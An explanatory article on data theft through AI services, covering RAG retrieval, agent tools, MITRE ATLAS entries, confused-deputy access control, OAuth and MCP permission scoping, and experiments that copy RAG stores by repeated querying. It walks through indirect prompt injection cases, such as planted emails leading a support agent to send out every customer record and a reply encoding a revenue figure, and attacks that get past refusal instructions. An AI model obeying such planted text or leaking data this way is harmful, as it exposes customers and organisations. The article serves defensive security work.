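# How adversaries collect data through AI services: RAG databases, agent tools and user-scoped permissions

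## What AI services can read, and how adversaries get to steer them

An AI service is any chatbot, assistant or agent that an organisation runs or rents and connects to its own data. Adversaries steal data through these services by getting them to give out information the adversaries have no right to see. The risk grew as organisations connected language models to their documents and business systems. An employee might ask an assistant for the travel policy, or a customer might ask an agent where a parcel is. To answer such questions, the service has to read policies, tickets, contracts or customer records, and anyone who can steer the model may be able to read them too. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, has had an entry for this, called "Data from AI Services", since September 2025.

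Two designs bring the data to the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop to finish a task. Tools are functions that, for example, search a mailbox, query a database or send an email. Many products use both designs.

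A hypothetical furniture retailer has a customer-service agent with four tools, which let it search the support mailbox, look up people and orders in the customer database, search a document store of manuals, warranty terms and internal procedures, and send email. Customers reach the agent through a chat window on the website, and staff reach it through an internal page. Any email to the support address also starts it automatically.

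### How a RAG system answers a question

Lewis and Perez (2020) introduced RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joining a trained language model to an external memory that it could search. Models at the time held a lot of factual knowledge in their parameters but used it imprecisely, and researchers had no good way to update that knowledge or trace an answer to its source. The combination set the state of the art on three open-domain question-answering tasks. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides a typical system into indexing, retrieval and generation.

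Indexing happens before users ask any questions. Software cleans the retailer's documents and splits them into passages, often a few paragraphs long. An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so "Refunds for delivery damage" and "my table arrived broken" should have nearby embeddings although they share no words. The passages and their embeddings form the RAG database.

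Retrieval begins when a question comes in. The system embeds the question in the same way and looks for the passages whose embeddings lie closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding *q* and a passage's embedding *p*:

similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The value is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. The database ranks the passages by this score and returns the best *k*, a number the builder sets. If the retailer's store holds 20,000 passages and *k* is 4, a question about a cracked tabletop returns only four passages, and a question about something else returns a different four. Some systems don't search by meaning. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) distinguishes dense retrieval,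 which uses embeddings, from sparse retrieval, which in practice mostly means matching words.

The formula doesn't account for who is asking. Unless the builder adds a permission check somewhere, the system ranks an internal memo on staff refund limits by the same formula as the public warranty page, and for some questions the memo will rank higher.

In the generation stage, the software combines the builder's standing instructions, the *k* passages and the user's question into a prompt, and the model uses it to write an answer. The user normally sees only the answer, but the model's input contains the full passages, so the model can repeat them word for word. Bodea and colleagues count five kinds of leakage in such systems. Four arise from data moving through the pipeline, starting with the stored dataset, and the fifth concerns what users type in.

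### How an agent reaches further

A basic RAG system searches once and then answers. An agent works in a loop and can search again with different words or turn to another source. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model its instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or the name of a tool with values for its inputs. If it names a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model, repeating this until the task is finished. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that in a coding agent, the model does the reasoning, while the harness executes commands, collects their output and manages permissions. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

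Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent why a sofa has not arrived. The agent looks up the order in the customer database, finds the carrier's last message in the mailbox, checks the delivery terms in the document store, and replies. The customer sees only the reply, although the agent read three company systems to produce it.

The model only writes a request for a lookup in the customer database. The harness performs the lookup with whatever credentials the builder supplied, which may give far broader access than the customer's own. Every result is added to the same conversation, so the input the model uses to choose its next tool call can contain both a stranger's email and a confidential record.

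A connector is a ready-made link between a model and a business system, which builders used to have to write by hand. According to OpenAI's *Apps* (2025), its connectors, now called apps, let ChatGPT search files and pull data from services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub once the user has completed an authentication and permissions step. Some connectors query the outside service live. Others, as Dataconomy's *How to use ChatGPT Connectors* (2025) explains, copy and index the content in advance so that answers come faster. With a live query, the outside service can decide what the user may read, whereas an indexed copy needs some way to preserve those permissions.

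The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for such links. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the AI developer Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025) describes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user works in, and it creates a separate client for each server it connects to. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates, either on the user's own machine or over the internet. If the retailer put its customer database behind one MCP server and its document store behind another, any AI application that supports the protocol could use both. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it announced the protocol's July 2026 version.

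That version made every request self-contained and put the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between client and server can block a tool without reading the message body. The header doesn't show whose records the call will fetch. The architecture also separates servers from each other, and a server should not see the whole conversation or look into other servers. This limits what a malicious server can collect, but the host still puts the results from all servers into the model's context, where they are no longer separated.

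OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, for example, answers questions about an organisation from the sources available to the user, including connected apps and custom apps the organisation built with MCP. One question can therefore draw on stores that an intruder would once have had to find and enter separately.

### "Data from AI Services" in the ATLAS catalogue

ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is a MITRE catalogue that sorts attacks into tactics (what the adversary is trying to achieve) and techniques (how they try to achieve it). MITRE created the entry "Data from AI Services" (AML.T0085) on 30 September 2025. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on the entry, which was one of the first 14 agent-focused techniques and subtechniques in the catalogue.

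According to MITRE, adversaries may use their access to an organisation's AI-enabled services "to collect proprietary or otherwise sensitive information". MITRE explains that organisations are making generative AI a central point of access to their data, so the AI service becomes a more valuable target as it gains connections.

The technique has two forms. In "RAG Databases" (AML.T0085.000), the adversary prompts the service to retrieve data from the RAG database, which can hold "the majority of an organization's internal documents". In "AI Agent Tools" (AML.T0085.001), the adversary prompts it to invoke tools, which may fetch data from many different services. How much the first form yields depends on what the organisation chose to index. The furniture retailer's document store contains manuals, terms and procedures, and a leak of these would be embarrassing. Customers' names, addresses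 and purchases are in the customer database, which only a tool can reach. At a law firm that has indexed its case files, the RAG database would hold the more sensitive data.

MITRE adds that an agent may have tools and data sources that its users cannot reach directly, and that adversaries may abuse this to collect data a regular user could not get. An adversary's reach is the set of records they could obtain through a service, given the permissions the service acts with. An agent with user-scoped permissions can read only what the person it is working for is allowed to read, which limits the adversary's reach to that person's access. If the agent runs on its own credentials, such as a service account, anyone who can steer it may gain that account's access.

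The catalogue has a separate technique for collecting passwords and access keys from RAG databases, since internal documents can contain credentials that nobody meant to index. An adversary who finds one can use it to access another system directly, without going through the AI service.

### Three positions an adversary may hold

In the ATLAS definition, the adversary already has some access to the service. That access can be very slight, because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A database engine can keep a command separate from the data inside it, and programmers have used that separation to make SQL injection, an older attack, rare on websites. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment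 of text, from all the text so far. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training the model to prioritize certain instructions or by marking outside material as data, but David C doubts that these measures will ever remove the problem entirely.

**An outsider who questions a public-facing agent.** Anyone can open the retailer's chat window and try to collect data by asking for it, which is called direct querying. This may require no trick if the agent looks up an order for anyone who supplies its number. When the model refuses, the adversary can rephrase the request, using each refusal for hints about what to try next. If the database tool runs on a service account with access to every customer's records, the model's refusals may be all that prevents the adversary from getting another customer's address. If the tool accepts only the customer number from the logged-in session,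 the adversary can retrieve only their own orders, however they phrase the request.

**An adversary may be an insider or may use a stolen account.** A temporary worker in the retailer's warehouse may have no login for the customer database but still be able to open the internal page and use its agent, which does have one. An outsider can reach the same page by taking over an employee's account. MITRE describes attackers using stolen access tokens, which software presents in place of a password, and stolen session cookies, which can get past some multi-factor checks because the victim has already logged in. In one case in its catalogue, an attacker who already had access to a victim's computer took the token of a desktop AI application. The attacker could then do everything the victim could do in that application, including reading past chats and uploaded files. User-scoped permissions would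 stop the warehouse worker from reading the customer database through the agent, but they help much less if the stolen account belongs to the head of customer service, who already has access to the database.

**An outsider can plant instructions in content that the agent will read** while working for someone else. This is called indirect prompt injection. For the retailer, an email to the support address is enough. MITRE points out that any public-facing application that accepts text could be used this way, including shared documents and ticketing systems, and that images such as scanned invoices can also contain instructions. Planted text can stay in a RAG database for a long time and affect several users who ask about its subject.

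An event can trigger an agent to act on planted text, without a person prompting it. ATLAS has a separate subtechnique for injections triggered by events, such as an arriving email, and ordinary product features now supply such events. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* describes conversations that receive new messages from a Slack channel the user has asked ChatGPT to monitor. It also describes tasks that start when an outside event occurs and pause for review if an action needs approval. If an email starts the retailer's agent overnight, when no employee is using it, it is not obvious whose permissions the agent should use.

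The positions can overlap, since an insider with an account can also plant text. In another MITRE case, a researcher with a non-administrator account in a Slack workspace posted a message in a public channel. Slack AI later retrieved that message while answering a different user, whose private channels the service could also read.

### Discovery, collection and exfiltration

An adversary in any of these positions has to find out what the service can reach, have it collect the data, and get the data out. ATLAS treats these steps as separate tactics.

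In discovery, an adversary learns how the AI service is set up. The MITRE entries list the data sources an agent can access, the tools it has and the events that activate it, which an adversary might learn from a configuration page or by asking the agent. In collection, the adversary gets the service to gather the data. "Data from AI Services" is a collection technique. In exfiltration, the adversary gets the data out. If the agent can write as well as read, the adversary may be able to use it for this step too. The catalogue's examples include having the agent send an email, edit a document or update a customer record, with the stolen data hidden in what looks like a normal action.

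In one MITRE case, researchers attacked an email-driven support agent much like the retailer's. They worked out from automatic replies that an agent was reading the inbox, that incoming mail activated it and that it could send mail. By sending more messages, they found that its knowledge sources included a file of account owners and that it had a tool for retrieving customer records. They then got the agent to retrieve the entire file and every record in the customer system, and to email the results to an address they chose. Of the 14 steps in the record, four are discovery, two are collection and one is exfiltration. Most of the data moved at the very end, after much probing. David C expects that attackers will usually need to refine their attempts, and suggests that failed tool calls could reveal the early stages of an attack.

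At the furniture retailer the three activities look different from each position:

| Adversary | Discovery | Collection | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger in the website chat | Asks what the agent can help with and notes which systems the answers draw on | Puts many questions about orders, customers and procedures | The chat replies carry the data out |
| Holder of an employee's account | Looks at the sources that the internal page shows beside its answers | Asks for long lists and whole documents | Copies the answers from the screen |
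| Sender of a planted email | Studies automatic replies for signs of an agent | The agent searches the database, mailbox or document store while processing the email | The agent's email tool, or another tool that sends text outside, carries the data out |

The stranger in the chat window collects and exfiltrates a record in nearly the same step, because the answer that contains the record goes straight to them. Restricting the outgoing email tool to verified customer addresses would not prevent this. The same restriction could help a great deal against the planted email. The agent might still retrieve a thousand customer records, but it would be unable to send them to the adversary unless the adversary found another tool that writes to a place they can read.

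## What access-control theory says an adversary can reach through an agent

The furniture retailer's agent can collect one customer's record or all of them, depending on whose permissions it uses. Computer scientists faced the same problem in the 1970s on shared machines where a program sometimes had more permissions than the person running it.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and staff gave it permission to save them in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging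 output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered that directory, so the output overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that has rights its caller lacks and is induced by the caller to use them on the caller's behalf.

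Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and give the right to use it. With capabilities, a customer would pass the compiler one for the output file, and could pass one for the billing file only if the customer already had it.

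An agent that runs on a service account is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, but the remedy is harder to apply. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output for different purposes, so a programmer could assign an authority to each. A model receives instructions and data as one input, and there is no reliable record of which part prompted a tool call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found no agent framework that applies the capability approach from end to end.

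In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* for two principles that limit the damage. Least privilege means that every program and user works with only the privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. If it stores the result of a check, it has to update that result when someone's rights change. The same applies to a RAG database that copies documents together with their permissions. When an employee loses access to a folder, the database must update its copy of the permissions, or the agent will keep quoting from the folder to that employee.

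Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "domain" for the objects a person or program can access directly at a given moment. An adversary's reach also includes what they can get indirectly by steering a program whose domain is larger than their own.

### What software can check and what it can't

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, restated the confused deputy for agents. They represent permissions as a graph, *R*, that links people, agents, tools and databases. If the pair (*x*, *y*) is in *R*, then *x* may access *y*. When an agent accesses a resource for a user, it acts as a confused deputy if

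(user, resource) ∉ *R* and (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to access the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, both parts of the condition hold.

Ordinary software can test this condition with two lookups in the permission lists, without needing to interpret the request. The first lookup gives the same result however persuasively the employee phrases the question.

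Siu and colleagues' definition of indirect prompt injection also has two parts, but it is much harder to test. An instruction behind the agent's action must have come from an unauthenticated source, and the action must not serve the user's task. To check the first part, software would have to trace the action back to the text that caused it, which Siu and colleagues call an open problem in interpretability. To check the second, it would have to judge whether the action serves the task. Another model can approximate that judgement, but an adversary may be able to fool that model too.

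An agent can therefore pass every permission check and still leak data. Suppose an employee who is allowed to read all customer records asks an agent to summarize today's emails, and one of the emails contains an instruction to gather those records and send them out. The employee is allowed to read every record the agent fetches, so the confused-deputy condition is never met.

The framework classifies known attacks from 87 papers, and its creators do not claim it covers every possible attack. It also assumes that the underlying permission lists work.

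### Reach under three designs

Let *P*(*x*) be the set of records that person *x* may read, *A* the set that the agent's own credentials open, and *T* the set that the current task needs. If the agent is working for user *u*, an adversary who can steer it has this reach:

- With the agent's own credentials, reach = *A*.
- With user-scoped permissions, reach = *P*(*u*).
- With permissions narrowed further to the task, reach = *P*(*u*) ∩ *T*, the records that the user may read and the task also needs.

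An adversary gains only the data they can reach through the agent and could not have read without it. Under user-scoped permissions, an adversary who queries the agent from their own account gains nothing, because the agent can read only what that account may already read. An adversary who plants text for a victim's agent to read gains access to whatever the victim may read and the adversary may not.

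In an invented example, an organisation has 1,000,000 documents, and its agent's service account can open all of them. An employee may read 20,000 and a customer may read 40. Task-level permissions cover that customer's 40 documents and 60 manuals and policies when the employee handles the customer's complaint, and five documents when the customer asks about an order.

| Adversary | Agent's own credentials | User-scoped permissions | Narrowed to the task |
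|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asking in the website chat | 1,000,000 | 40 | 5 per task, up to 40 over many tasks |
| Employee asking on the internal page | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 100 per task, up to 20,000 over many tasks |
| Thief using that employee's account | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 100 per task, up to 20,000 over many tasks |
| Outsider whose planted text the agent reads while working for the employee | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 100 |
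| Outsider whose planted text the agent reads while working for the customer | 1,000,000 | 40 | 5 |

User scoping makes the largest difference to people who ask from their own accounts. With the service account, the customer can reach 999,960 documents they have no right to read, and the employee can reach 980,000. User-scoped permissions reduce both numbers to zero.

A thief with the employee's account still gets 20,000 documents, or 2% of the store, and has no right to any of them. Narrowing permissions to the task mostly just slows the thief down, because the thief chooses the tasks and can start a new one for each customer.

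The outsider who plants text can also reach 20,000 documents under user-scoped permissions, because the agent is working for an employee who is allowed to read them. Task-level permissions cut this outsider's reach to 100 documents, because the victim chooses the task and the outsider can reach only the documents it covers.

User scoping limits what an adversary can reach through each user, but not how many users can be affected by text planted in a RAG database. The adversary's total reach is everything that any affected user may read. If 50 employees could each read a different 20,000 documents, and the agent read the planted text while working for each of them, the adversary could reach all 1 million documents. Real permissions overlap, so the total would normally be smaller.

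These figures are upper limits for an adversary who can steer the agent perfectly. In practice, the model may refuse, a search may return only a few passages at a time, and an adversary who plants text still needs a way to send the data out.

Counting the documents an agent can reach can also understate the harm. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent can combine records, tickets and messages that the user is allowed to read, and draw a commercially sensitive conclusion that none of them contains. Similarly, database researchers have long known that a series of permitted statistical queries can reveal a protected value. Limiting each tool separately doesn't prevent such inferences.

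### How builders give an agent its user's permissions

Most online services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. The application receives an access token with scopes, which are named permissions such as "files.read".

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to the links between agents and tools. Suppose the retailer puts its customer database behind an MCP server and an employee's agent needs to look up an order:

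1. The client in the employee's application sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the scopes it requires and a pointer to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens.
2. The client opens the employee's browser at the authorization server, where the employee approves the access.
3. The authorization server issues a token for that one MCP server.
4. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

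The MCP server must reject tokens meant for any other service. It also must not pass the employee's token on to systems behind it, and needs a separate token for those, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that forwarding a token can bypass controls such as rate limits and leave the wrong identity in the logs.

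The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines one way to obtain the separate token. The MCP server presents the employee's token to an authorization server and receives a new token for the customer database that still represents the employee. Developers often call the new token an on-behalf-of token.

The standard covers both impersonation, where the database can't distinguish the agent from the employee, and delegation, where the token identifies both. Either can limit the agent to the employee's 20,000 documents, but delegation is more useful after a leak because investigators can see which queries the agent made. In the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that OAuth's existing specifications have no consistent way to record that an agent is acting for a user across different kinds of token.

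A builder can follow the MCP rules and still create a confused deputy. Authorization is optional in the protocol. A server that runs as a local program is supposed to take its credentials from its environment, so its access depends on the key the builder put there. A client can also authenticate on its own behalf, with no user involved. A server that checks the employee's token may still query the database through a service account, because the rules require a separate token for the database but don't require it to be the employee's. The server then has to apply the employee's limits itself, and if the builder forgets that filter, the employee can reach everything the service account can.

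The employee's identity also has to come from a source the model cannot change. When an MCP server stores data for a user between requests, such as a shopping cart, Model Context Protocol recommends that it tie the data to the user ID in the verified token and ignore any ID the client supplies. The retailer's order lookup should likewise take the customer number from the login, not from the model.

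The protocol's documents also describe a confused deputy that involves no language model. Some MCP servers connect to an outside service under a single fixed identity for all their clients. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may skip its approval screen next time. An attacker who registers their own client and gets the user to click a link can then obtain access in the user's name. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask the user to approve each client separately.

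### Why scopes don't confine an agent to its task

When an employee approves "files.read" so that the agent can deal with one complaint, the agent gets access to all 20,000 documents. Surapani and colleagues explain that such a scope doesn't record the task's purpose, which documents the task needs, who may receive their contents, how many calls the agent may make, or that access should end when the task does.

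MCP partly limits an agent's access. Its servers should list the scopes that the current operation requires, and a client can request more when it needs them. But each new request should include the scopes the client requested earlier, so that it doesn't lose permissions it may still need. Over a long session, the token can therefore accumulate permissions from tasks the agent finished hours ago.

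OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension can describe a single transaction in detail. Surapani and colleagues argue that the token format is no longer the main obstacle. The difficulty is turning a request such as "sort out this complaint" into a list of permitted records and actions that software can enforce. If a model writes the list, a manipulated prompt may lead it to permit more than the task requires.

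The retailer can avoid this problem for routine work. A complaint form already identifies the customer, so ordinary code can limit the agent to that customer's records and the relevant manuals before the model reads the complaint. Access is harder to limit for open-ended requests. An employee who asks why returns rose in March may need documents that nobody could have listed in advance, and a tight limit would make the agent useless for that question.

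Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege to the choice of documents and also to which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what values the model puts into the call, how much of the result goes back to the model, and what a second agent inherits when the first delegates part of the job. For example, the retailer's lookup tool could return a delivery date without the address and phone number stored with it.

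Their review found that the agent controls in Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services cover only part of this. They can restrict which kinds of tool an agent may call and which role it has. However, the service that receives the call can identify the agent but not the task that justified the call or what the human user had delegated.

### The permission mitigations in ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS added three mitigations for agent permissions on 29 October 2025, a month after the entry on data from AI services.

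| Mitigation | Where it applies | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| M0026, Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration | Agents with more rights than a normal user, or with several users | Access rules based on roles or attributes, and only the permissions that the agent's tasks require |
| M0027, Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration | Agents that represent one user | Access delegated from the user's account, no permissions the user would not have, and removal of the agent when its role ends |
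| M0028, AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration | Tools that several agents share | Tools that take on the identity, permissions and restrictions of the agent calling them |

M0027 corresponds to user-scoped permissions, and an organisation that applies it to an agent prevents that agent from becoming a confused deputy. M0026 is for agents that need broader rights, and is meant to limit those rights.

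The effect of M0028 depends on the agent's own permissions, because a shared tool takes on those permissions. If the agent has its user's permissions, so does the tool. If the agent runs on a service account that can open a million documents, the tool can open them too. Builders who apply M0028 alone may believe they have restricted a tool when they have only given it the agent's broad access.

None of the three prevents planted text from making the agent use rights that the victim legitimately has. MITRE ATLAS covers that in a separate mitigation, M0030, which recommends restricting tool calls once untrusted data has entered the model's context. The harness might stop making calls automatically, or ask the user to confirm each one. But an agent that reads customers' emails handles untrusted data in nearly every task. Confirming every lookup would remove much of the benefit of having an agent,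 so the retailer would probably have to reserve confirmation for actions that change records or send data out. MITRE ATLAS likewise suggests requiring more human approval for tasks with more serious consequences.

### Agents that run without a user

User-scoped permissions can't be applied when an email starts the retailer's agent overnight, because no user has logged in. Siu and colleagues restrict their framework to one agent acting for one authenticated user, so their condition can't be checked in this case.

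If the agent uses its service account, anyone who knows the support address may be able to reach all 1,000,000 documents in the example. If it uses the permissions of the manager who set it up, that number falls to 20,000, but the manager is asleep and may have approved the access months ago. Surapani and colleagues call this authorization decay, where a token may still be valid although the task it was meant for has ended or changed.

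The retailer could instead give the agent the permissions of the customer who wrote the email. Before the model reads the message, ordinary software would match the sender to a customer account and limit the agent to that customer's 40 documents. If the sender matched no account, the agent could reach only public information. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless it has a reason to grant it.

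The match is weaker evidence than a login, since people can forge a sender's address. A forger could direct the agent to another customer's 40 documents, but if the agent can reply only to the address in that customer's account, the answer goes to the real customer.

This arrangement suits jobs that concern a single customer. An overnight agent that looks for a faulty batch of table legs has to compare complaints from hundreds of people, so no individual customer's permissions would be enough. It needs a privileged account of the kind M0026 covers, with access to complaints and product numbers but perhaps not to addresses or payment details. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval from a person for actions with serious consequences, including messages to outsiders. The overnight agent would then draft its emails and hold them until morning, losing some of the speed that led the retailer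 to automate the work.

### Answers that other people will read

User-scoped permissions depend on who is asking, but other people may read the answer. In *Position*, a Microsoft paper, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should check the permissions of everyone involved in an interaction.

In the main example from Bhatt and colleagues, Bob sends Alice an email with a hidden instruction, and Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches her documents, finds a confidential revenue figure and encodes it in the draft as the date of a proposed meeting. Alice sees an ordinary reply and sends it, and Bob recovers the figure from the date. Alice is allowed to read the revenue figure, so user-scoped permissions allow the search. Her review doesn't catch the leak because nothing in the draft looks confidential, and they point out that an output filter would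 have the same difficulty.

They propose that an assistant should retrieve a document only if everyone who will receive the answer may read it. For participants 1 to *n*, the permitted set is

*P*(1) ∩ *P*(2) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*n*)

If Alice copies in Charlie, the assistant has to check Charlie's permissions too. In a document that several people write together, it has to check the permissions of everyone who can read it. If a source fails this check, an assistant that sends messages by itself must leave the source out. An assistant that only drafts messages can ask Alice for explicit consent to use it. She would then learn that a reply about a meeting draws on a revenue report, which she could not have told from the draft alone.

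In the illustrative example, the rule closes much of the gap that user scoping leaves. The employee may read 20,000 documents and the customer 40. If the employee's 20,000 include the customer's 40, the assistant can draw only on those 40 when it replies to an email in which the customer has planted text, and the customer can already read them. With user-scoped permissions alone, the assistant could have drawn on all 20,000.

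The rule protects data only from the participants it counts. Planted text could get the agent to send data to some other address or website, so the software must check the destination of each tool call as well as checking Alice and Bob. Siu and colleagues include this check in a property they call data isolation, which requires that each source of the data has permission to pass it to each destination.

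The same reasoning applies to a shared channel. A manager at the retailer might ask the agent a question in a channel with 30 members, and the agent might answer from a salary document that only the manager may read. All 30 members would see the answer, even without an attack. Under Bhatt and colleagues' rule, the agent could use only documents that all 30 may read. It could also answer the manager privately, where user-scoped permissions are enough.

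This protection makes the assistant less useful. The set of permitted documents usually shrinks with each new participant, and one temporary worker in the channel may rule out most of the useful ones. The problem is worst for messages to outsiders, because people often write to customers to tell them something the customers could not look up, such as when the next delivery of oak tables will reach the warehouse. A strict rule would exclude the internal schedule that contains the answer. The assistant could ask the employee for consent, but an employee who gets such requests all day may start to approve them without reading.

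Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to models that companies train on their own documents, so a person may use such a model only if they may read everything in its training data. When Bob works for another company, there may be no suitable internal model, and the assistant then has to use a general public one.

The guarantee also depends on the permission lists, which Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge can be wrong or change over time. If someone has accidentally shared the salary document with the whole company, the rule will let the agent quote it in any internal channel. Someone who joins the channel later may be able to scroll back to an answer that was safe for everyone in it when the agent wrote it.

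The retrieval rule has also been tried less in practice than the training rule. Microsoft offers a version of the training rule in Copilot Tuning. For retrieval, Bhatt and colleagues present an argument and a worked attack, but they don't measure how many useful documents an assistant would lose access to in a typical company.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described the underlying problem as putting strings on information, which means keeping some control over it after releasing it. In their example, a tax adviser may see a client's income but must not pass it on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. ADEPT, a system of the time, labelled each new file with the highest secrecy level of the data used to create it. An assistant could label its answers the same way, but if it drew on 20 documents and one was confidential, the whole answer would be confidential, and an employee could not send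 it to a customer.

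## Experiments that copy a RAG database by asking it questions

An adversary whose questions can reach 20,000 passages can extract only a few at a time, and the model may refuse to reveal them. Since 2024, researchers have built RAG systems, questioned them as an ordinary user would, and counted how much of the database they recovered. Most of these test systems don't check permissions, so the adversary can reach the whole database. The experiments measure how fast an adversary can extract the passages and how much filters on the questions, passages and answers slow the extraction.

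### Why each question has two jobs

To copy something from a RAG database, a question has to bring passages the adversary hasn't seen yet into the prompt and get the model to reveal them. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) divides the query into text for the search to match and an instruction for what the model should do with the results. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also includes a third part, wording meant to get past the model's refusals.

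The system embeds the whole question, so repeating a long command in every question makes the embeddings more similar, and the search keeps returning the same passages. A short question on a new topic retrieves new passages, but the model then answers in its own words and includes only what is relevant to the question.

Suppose a competitor wants to copy the furniture retailer's document store, which holds 20,000 passages and returns four per question. Even if every question brought back four new passages, the competitor would need 20,000 / 4 = 5,000 questions. He and colleagues call this number the theoretical minimum. Real attacks need far more, because some passages come back again and again. Most of them run a loop:

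1. The adversary's software sends a question and receives the answer.
2. It picks out the material that seems to come from the store and discards anything it already has.
3. It chooses the next topic, using what it has found so far or text from elsewhere.
4. It repeats this until the questions run out or the answers stop bringing anything new.

The attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next topic and in how openly they ask for the text.

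### What the percentages count

A paper that reports "60% extraction" may mean any of several things.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the store | Distinct documents recovered, divided by all documents in the store | The same haul is a large share of a small store and a tiny share of a big one |
| New passages per passage retrieved | Distinct passages, divided by all passages the searches returned | The size of the store, and whether the model revealed the passages |
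| Verbatim overlap | How closely the answer matches the wording of the source | Facts that the model puts in other words |
| Facts recovered | Hidden facts about a document that turn up in the answers | Facts that nobody thought to test for |
| Success rate | Questions that draw out anything from the store | Answers that repeat what the adversary already has |

Qi and colleagues use the second of these measures to compare how well attacks explore a store. For a series of questions, it is

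retrieval score = distinct target passages retrieved / total passages retrieved

If the competitor asks 100 questions and the searches return 400 passages, 240 of them distinct, the score is 240 / 400, or 60%. Those 240 passages are 1.2% of the 20,000 in the store.

Success rates can mislead in a similar way. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) re-ran an attack from *Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio and colleagues, 2024) on undefended stores of medical dialogues, Harry Potter text and Pokémon facts. The attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of questions, but its extraction efficiency was only 0.12 to 0.19. Nearly every question extracted something, but most of it was probably repetition.

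### From fixed questions to adaptive ones

*The Good and the Bad* (Zeng et al., 2024) and *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi et al., 2025) describe two early attacks that set the pattern. Both attacks added a plain request for the retrieved text to randomly chosen snippets, and neither used the answers to choose the next question.

He and colleagues re-ran both attacks on stores of 1,000 entries. Each question returned ten documents, so copying a whole store would take at least 100 questions. They allowed each attack 300 questions and counted a document as recovered only if the answer reproduced it nearly word for word. On a store of medical dialogues with no special defence, Zeng's attack recovered 23% to 24% of the entries from systems that used Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. The *Spill the Beans* attack recovered between 5.5% and 19.3%.

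The researchers then added an instruction to the system prompt telling the model not to disclose the stored text. Both attacks fell to 1% or less on Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only to 8.0% and 17.8% on DeepSeek, which followed the instruction less reliably.

Their own attack, SECRET, adapts in two ways. It uses other language models to search for wording that the target will accept, and it alternates between jumping to new subjects and exploring around documents it has already found. With the defensive instruction in place, it recovered this much of the medical store:

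| Model behind the test system | After 100 questions | After 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 49.4% |

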